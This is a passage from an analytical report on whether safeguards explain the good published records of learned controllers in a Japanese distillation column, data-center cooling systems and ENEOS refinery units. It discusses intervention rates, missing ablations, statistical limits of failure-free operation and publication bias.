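The earlier stages filled part of the gap. According to the Liaison Council, the test data were a year of real plant records, so engineers could see which valve positions the controller would have chosen in August, but not how the column would have responded. If the six months of hand entry lasted until January 2022, they began in July 2021, so operators were filtering the controller's moves during part of a summer.

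After the restart, new conditions came gradually with the seasons. The controller ran on mild spring days before hot ones, and if a level had drifted a little further each week, the staff would have had time to react. This gradual exposure helps with slow changes, such as changes in average temperature, but not with a sudden summer storm, which arrives at full strength the first time.

The restart was less gradual in other respects. The maintenance work had modified the plant, a revised version of the controller took over in April, and the weather was getting warmer. If the level had become unstable in May, any of these three changes could have been the cause. Yokogawa reports no such problem. This success is easier to interpret than a failure would have been, because it shows that the new version coped with the modified plant and the new season together.

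### When the controller changes between stages

Evidence from an earlier stage applies fully only if the controller stays the same. It is unclear whether the column's controller did, because Yokogawa has given conflicting accounts of the restart. According to *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), the model resumed without retraining, but according to the customer story, a revised version started in April 2022. Both could be true if the old version restarted first and the new one replaced it a few weeks later, but neither account describes that sequence.

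If the customer story is right, operators spent six months reviewing a different version from the one that ran for the following year. If the later version was revised using data from the 35-day run, it can't have had its own six-month review, because that run ended on February 21 and the later version was in control by April.

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on how different the versions are. Engineers can measure the difference by giving both versions the same recorded situations and comparing the valve positions they output. If the positions differ by less than one percentage point in 97% of situations, reviewers can concentrate on the other 3%. This comparison is easy to run, but it misses situations that only the new version would create. Yokogawa doesn't report having made such a comparison.

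Daily retraining makes the problem worse, because BCOOLER could have used about 90 different models in a three-month test, too many to review each one at length. Its record is therefore stronger evidence about the training procedure and the surrounding checks together than about any particular model.

Engineers usually plan to restore the old version if a new one fails, as the column's staff do. This is faster than reversing changes to equipment, which can take weeks. But it works only if somebody notices that the new version is worse and the old one suits present conditions. If the revised version had failed in August 2022, manual control would have been safer than restoring an earlier version, because the only one with a record of direct control had earned it in winter, before the plant was modified. The staff now have a better version to fall back on, because their current one has run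 through several summers.

The column's record can't justify giving authority to a controller for a different process. *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), ENEOS Materials' progress report to a council of government and industry, says that the company had started a second AI control project and was preparing the training data. The new controller will have its own model and its own errors, so it needs its own review and its own first summer. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Purdum's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), estimates that a deployment takes one to two years. The Yokkaichi column took about 17 months to reach direct control.

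## Whether the published record shows that the measures worked

Learned controllers ran real plants for months or years, and the companies that built and used them reported good results and few problems. The case that the protective measures deserve the credit has four premises:

1. Without the measures, the controllers would have exploited errors in their models.
2. The measures were in force while the controllers ran.
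3. The controllers seldom violated their constraints.
4. Nothing else explains this better than the measures do.

If all four are true, the measures probably prevented violations. The published evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### What controllers do without protection

Companies don't run unprotected controllers on production plants, so there is little direct evidence of what one would do. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come closest to providing it in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on existing records, without practice on the plant or in a simulator. They worked in a commercial data center, which could not tolerate any safety violation, and also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Several controllers took turns running the unit for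 six hours at a time. Every two minutes, the controller in use chose only a temperature setpoint. The air in the cold aisle had to stay at or below 22°C.

Two of the learned controllers saved energy but did badly on the temperature limit. One, the Cooling Control Algorithm (CCA), normally learns by interacting with a simulator. Here it learned from fixed records, without the safeguards that offline methods add against overoptimistic predictions about unfamiliar actions, so it is a reasonable stand-in for an unprotected optimizer. The other, conservative Q-learning (CQL), did badly even though it has such a safeguard, which lowers its estimates for actions outside the records.

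These results don't prove that model errors were to blame. If training enforces a limit only through a penalty for warm air, a controller may break the limit because it correctly predicts that the energy saved will outweigh the penalty.

There are also hints from BCOOLER's buildings. Luo and colleagues write that the early model's insensitivity to actions strongly affected the controller's performance. They later added hand-written rules to reduce constraint violations further, because the model couldn't always predict which actions would cause one. So the check on predicted outcomes must have let through more violations than the team wanted, although the model's short horizon probably caused some of them. It's plausible that every one of these controllers would have violated more constraints without protection, but how many more is unknown.

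### How often the measures changed a decision

A measure that is in force but never changes a command can't be credited with preventing failures. Engineers therefore need to know its intervention rate, the share of decisions in which it changed the command. If an uncertainty filter in the 49°F plant rejected the optimizer's first choice in 3% of decisions, it would act about nine times a day, and engineers could examine the choices it blocked.

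Gamble and Gao's 2018 announcement gives no violation rate for Google's data centers and no intervention rate for any of the eight safety mechanisms. The useful intervention rate would be how often the software discarded the action it would otherwise have chosen. The share of all candidate actions discarded wouldn't be enough, because most of those would have been rejected for their energy use anyway.

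Luo and colleagues publish BCOOLER's selection rule in full but don't report how often it changed the choice. They describe occasions when the plant went back to its conventional controller, so at least that protection was used. The causes they mention are conflicting limits and bad sensor data, and they don't link any occasion to an exploited model error.

The published accounts of Yokogawa's distillation column mention limits on the commands but not how many commands the limits altered. The reported results would look the same whether the policy reached those limits every hour or never.

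### BCOOLER's record on its constraints

The evidence on constraint violations is best for BCOOLER, because Luo and colleagues compared it with a conventional controller on alternating days. For one of the two sites, they chart how well each controller satisfied each outcome constraint over the whole experiment. They report that BCOOLER satisfied the constraints most of the time, "at a comparable rate" to the conventional controller. Elsewhere they write that it respected the building managers' constraints, which on its own overstates its compliance.

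This result counts in BCOOLER's favor because the controller sometimes ran the supply water up to the limit to save energy. An optimizer with a bad model that works at a limit should break it more often than cautious fixed rules do.

But a "comparable" result could still include a fair amount of exploitation. In a three-month test, each controller has about 1,000 hours after the team discards the first two hours of each day. Suppose the conventional controller breaks some limit in 5% of its hours, mostly because the limit is too tight. Suppose BCOOLER does the same, and also breaks a limit in another 1% of its hours by exploiting model errors. The totals would be about 50 hours and 60 hours. Chance alone would quite often produce a difference that large, even if every hour were independent of the one before, which it isn't. The ten hours of exploited errors would therefore be hard to detect.

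The limits that were too tight make this worse, because they fill the count with violations nobody considers important. A better count would leave those limits out and record the size and duration of each remaining violation, so that water 0.1°F too warm for five minutes is not treated the same as water 3°F too warm for an afternoon.

### The missing removal tests

The standard test of whether a component matters is an ablation, in which researchers remove the component and compare the results. Luo and colleagues report no ablations for BCOOLER because the live tests were too short to compare versions of it.

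Testing whether a single measure works could take more than two years. Suppose a plant has a violation on one day in 20 with the measure and on one day in 10 without it. By a rough calculation, engineers would need about 430 days with the measure and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The building would be less well protected for half of that time.

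In an easier test, the software would also compute what it would have chosen at each decision without the uncertainty margin, and log that choice without sending it. Comparing the two choices would show how often the margin changed the decision, with little extra computation and no risk to the plant. It wouldn't show whether the blocked actions would have broken a limit, but engineers could run those actions in a simulator such as the one DeepMind later built for cooling plants.

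Zhan and colleagues tested, in their test room, the effect of removing each of two features from the model their controller relies on. The first is a network that reflects which sensors and cooling units are near each other. The second uses time-reversal symmetry, a physical principle. One part of the model predicts how temperatures will change, another reconstructs the change backward, and training penalizes any disagreement between the two. Removing either feature made the model's predictions worse, especially several steps ahead. Removing the symmetry also reduced the controller's energy savings at both low and high server loads.

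The result they discuss is energy efficiency, though, so the test provides little evidence about whether the symmetry prevents violations. They also multiplied the penalty for warm air by 5 and by 10. The temperature stayed within its limit every time and energy use barely changed, so the stronger penalty did no harm. To learn whether the penalty was protecting the servers, they would have had to weaken or remove it, and a room with 22 test servers seems a good place to do that.

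### Two different claims about the distillation column

The column's record consists of two separate claims by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. Sakura said that there was no manual takeover and no off-spec product during the 35 days of direct control in early 2022, and that there were no "model-related problems" over the period of more than four years. Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's own user conference, and Control Global published the claims in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored.

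The claim about the 35 days is fairly strong because a takeover either happened or didn't, and the plant tests its product. Yokogawa was slightly more cautious at the time, announcing that "basically" no human intervention had been required.

The claim about the four years is weaker because somebody has to decide which problems are related to the model. If the liquid level dropped during a storm and an operator stepped in, the staff might blame the storm, even if a policy trained in a better simulator would have coped with it. The claim would also be true if operators had switched the controller off many times for other reasons.

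Neither claim shows how often the controller violated its constraints, because the level could exceed its limit for ten minutes without spoiling the product or prompting anyone to take over.

The other evidence comes from the supplier. A Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing, for its article *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, that the controller was still running the column as of the previous December. The magazine gave Yokogawa an award for the project in the same month. The claims may still be true, since ENEOS Materials pays for any bad product and is unlikely to keep a troublesome controller for four years as a favor to its supplier. But the company could easily tolerate occasional small violations and never mention them at a conference.

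### What a clean record can prove

Even if both claims are completely accurate, a period without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of each other, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

e^(−λ*T*).

This chance falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 3/*T*. For the 35-day run, *T* is 840 hours, and the limit is one failure per 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. Four years of continuous operation would be about 35,000 hours, which would lower the limit to about one failure per 11,700 hours, or one every 16 months. The column stopped for maintenance during those years, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

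Safety standards require much lower rates. For a safety function that works continuously, the international standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and fewer than one per million hours at SIL 2.

| Failure rate to establish | Failure-free hours needed | Years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| One per 280 hours | 840 | 0.1 |
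| One per 11,700 hours | 35,000 | 4 |
| One per 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 |
| One per million hours (SIL 2) | 3,000,000 | 340 |

The column's operating record would thus have to be almost nine times as long to qualify the controller for even the lowest level. This is a good reason not to rely on a learned controller as a safety function, and ENEOS Materials doesn't, since it kept the plant's interlocks. The comparison doesn't show that the controller is unreliable, because its true failure rate may be far below the limit. An off-spec batch is also much milder than the dangerous failures that count under the standard.

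The risk of an accident depends on the controller and the interlocks together. Suppose every controller failure required an interlock to act, and the interlock failed one time in ten, the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows for a rarely used function. The 35-day record would then be compatible with a dangerous event every 2,800 hours, or about every four months. The four-year record would be compatible with one about every 13 years. The longer record is therefore much stronger evidence, even though its definition of failure is vaguer.

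The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for exploited model errors, because an error has no effect until the plant reaches the conditions where the model is wrong. If those conditions occur only in the hottest week of the year, four summers amount to four trials. Four trials without a failure are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a 53% chance of failure in the next hot week. If Yokogawa's account of a revision in April 2022 is right, the 35,000 hours also cover at least two versions of the controller.

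### Other explanations for the good results

The plants may have been easy to control despite errors in the models. The column changes slowly enough for a person to control it with about four corrections an hour, so a policy that reads the level has time to correct its mistakes. If a valve movement raises the level by one point instead of the predicted two, the policy can open the valve further at the next step.

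With only two valves, there were also few combinations of settings for which a model error could make a bad choice look good. The column's controller had to keep the level near a target, so moving far from it in either direction was bad. In BCOOLER, by contrast, every extra degree of water temperature saved energy, up to the limit.

However, the experiment in the small server room suggests that a slow plant and a simple task aren't enough for a learned controller to succeed. CCA and CQL had just one setpoint to adjust, every two minutes, and they still did badly on the temperature limit, although Zhan and colleagues had deliberately made that limit stricter than usual.

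A usable fallback is another possible explanation. In BCOOLER's buildings, returning to conventional control may have cut short some violations that the other measures failed to prevent. This can't explain the column's first 35 days, because nobody took over from the controller in that period, but having a fallback may have allowed the companies to attempt the run.

The choice of which process to control probably matters most. Sakura says the team didn't want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. It looked for a process that needed frequent operator actions and had a clear control objective, useful process data, and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. Operators who already run a process by hand know which actions are safe and can take over. Good data make it easier to build an accurate simulator. Manual control also leaves plenty to improve, so the controller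 could save steam without coming close to a dangerous condition.

The choice of column also made the job harder in one respect. In a Korean version of its customer story, Yokogawa says it wanted to prove that its AI could handle a process where PID and APC don't work well. So the column was difficult for conventional automation but manageable for people. That made it a sensible place to start but a poor sample of chemical plants in general.

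Finally, companies are more likely to announce successes than failures. Suppose 20 companies each try a learned controller for 35 days (840 hours), and each controller fails about once in that time on average. About seven of the 20 would see no failure. If only those seven issued press releases, the public record would show no failures.

The size of this effect is unknown, but the literature is thin. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of methods for controlling cooling or computing work in data centers. Eighteen had tested their methods only in simulation, and three reported results from a production facility. Only work on safe reinforcement learning reported constraint violations. Ullah and colleagues also warn that industrial results are systematically under-published. One person coded the papers from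 their abstracts, so the counts could be slightly off, but the literature would still be thin with a few more production studies.

These explanations don't rule out that the measures also worked. A plant that tolerates poor control actions and a well-chosen action limit can both help, and the published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

### A production data center without a simulator

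The commercial data center where Zhan and colleagues worked, which hosts a large video-sharing website in China, is a harder case than the column in several ways. The learned policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms every five minutes, with up to 22 commands at once. It was trained on 15 months of records from one room and 20 from the other, all from PID controllers that had seldom varied their actions, and BCOOLER's first models had failed under these conditions.

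Several measures guarded against the policy exploiting errors in the model. Training penalized the policy for departing from recorded actions and for choosing actions that violated time-reversal symmetry. Engineers inspected the policy's choices before it controlled any equipment. During operation, the software averaged each command with the four before it, so a sudden jump took 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full. The data center's operator at first let the policy control only four units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven.

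Zhan and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violation of the safety or operating limits. Unlike the press releases, the paper passed peer review at a machine-learning conference. It isn't fully independent, because the company Global Data Solutions helped fund the work and employs four of the 13 authors.

By the same formula, the violation rate is at most one per 670 hours. But the policy controlled only some of the units for much of the operating time behind that figure. While it ran four units, the others stayed under PID control and could compensate for its mistakes. The paper lists times for two runs in which the policy controlled all the units, about 24 and 55 hours. Those two runs alone only rule out rates above one violation per 26 hours.

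The policy also seems to have saved energy without approaching the temperature limit. It kept the cold aisles well below the 25°C threshold, and in one two-day comparison they were slightly cooler than under PID control. Most of the saving came from slower fans. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed together use a quarter of the power of one at full speed and move about as much air. A controller that coordinates the units can therefore save a lot of energy without making anything warmer. Because the aisles stayed well below the limit, it was rarely, if ever, tested. BCOOLER's comparable violation rate, with the water right at its limit, is better evidence about constraint exploitation than Zhan and colleagues' zero violations.

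They acknowledge that they tested only one commercial site and that penalties in the reward may not keep the servers safe under some special conditions. They suggest instead using methods that treat limits as constraints.

### Larger and faster plants

The largest deployment is at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, where the company and Preferred Networks extended their system from butadiene extraction to crude oil. ENEOS (2024) announced that it had run an atmospheric distillation unit, which separates crude oil into its main products, continuously since January 2024. The unit has as many as 930 sensors, and the system monitors 24 key quantities. It adjusts 13 valves at once, compared with nine on the butadiene unit and two at Yokkaichi. If each valve had five possible movements, 13 valves would allow about 1.2 billion combinations, and plant records can cover only a tiny part of them.

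Switching to a different crude oil is also a severe and regular test of the system on the crude unit, because the column's feed changes quickly and conditions may move away from those the model represents well. ENEOS says that the system stays stable through these switches and is steadier and more efficient than manual control. The announcement includes a chart of one switch. Its other results chart had already appeared in the announcement about the butadiene unit, so it gives no further evidence about the crude unit.

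The system has evidently stayed in use. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both Kawasaki units as in regular operation, and ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026) still presents the crude unit as a leading example of the company's use of AI. But the 2024 announcement describes no safeguards. It also doesn't give a count of violations or takeovers, or state that there were none, so the operating hours can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate. The Kawasaki units show that a learned controller can run 13 valves to its owner's satisfaction, but not which protections, if any, made that possible.

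Some measures should carry over to large plants more easily than others. Software can check the ranges of 13 valves as reliably as those of two. Human review gets much harder, because an operator who can judge two proposed movements can't judge how 13 will act together. Zhan and colleagues could give their policy control of a few cooling units at a time because the units are alike and the rest could compensate, but a crude column has no duplicates that could compensate for it.

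The published record has hardly any evidence about fast plants. Most of the learned controllers with a published interval acted every five minutes. Google's server-floor controller acted every 30 seconds, but its cost comparison used only one day of learned control. In the 49°F plant, the water took 16 minutes to pass the limit. If it warmed ten times as fast, it would pass the limit in under two minutes, before a monitor that reads the sensor every five minutes had detected the rise. Fallback and human override would then be too late, and nearly all the protection would have to come from limits and checks that act before the command.

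### The critics' case and the operators' case

Critics point out that outsiders can't check most of these results. Jadhav and Liu repeat the complaint that Google's 40% saving was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible. The complaint is fair, since Google announced the figure in a blog post. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a study of cooling the Frontier supercomputer, argues that operators of critical equipment would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimizer. It proposes small adjustments that people can audit.

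Rawat warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, relies on accurate simulators, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. This concern applies to the Yokkaichi column, whose policy came from a simulator that nobody has publicly compared with the plant.

Operators can answer that they never claimed the model was safe by itself. Sakura's advice is to choose the right problem, proceed step by step and "never depend on AI alone". On this view it doesn't matter much which layer prevented a given violation, as long as the layers together kept the product good and the plant safe. Yokogawa's consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan, quoted in Chemical Processing, says that plants still need a person to make sure the AI isn't "going haywire". The operators have also spent money on this judgment by keeping the controllers for years and extending them to new units.

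The operators' answer is a good reason to keep running a controller that has worked well on a particular plant. It's much less useful to engineers at the next plant, who have to decide which protections they can safely leave out. The column may have done well because of six months of human review, in which case a company that skips the review is taking a serious risk. But if the reason was that the process is slow and has two valves, the same review may not be enough for a unit with 13.

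More companies will soon face that decision. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the latest version of its CENTUM plant control system supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. It went on sale on November 19, 2026. At Yokkaichi, alarms and interlocks in the ordinary control system protected the column from the learned controller. When one product includes both the learned controller and these protections, buyers should ask whether a single fault could disable them together.
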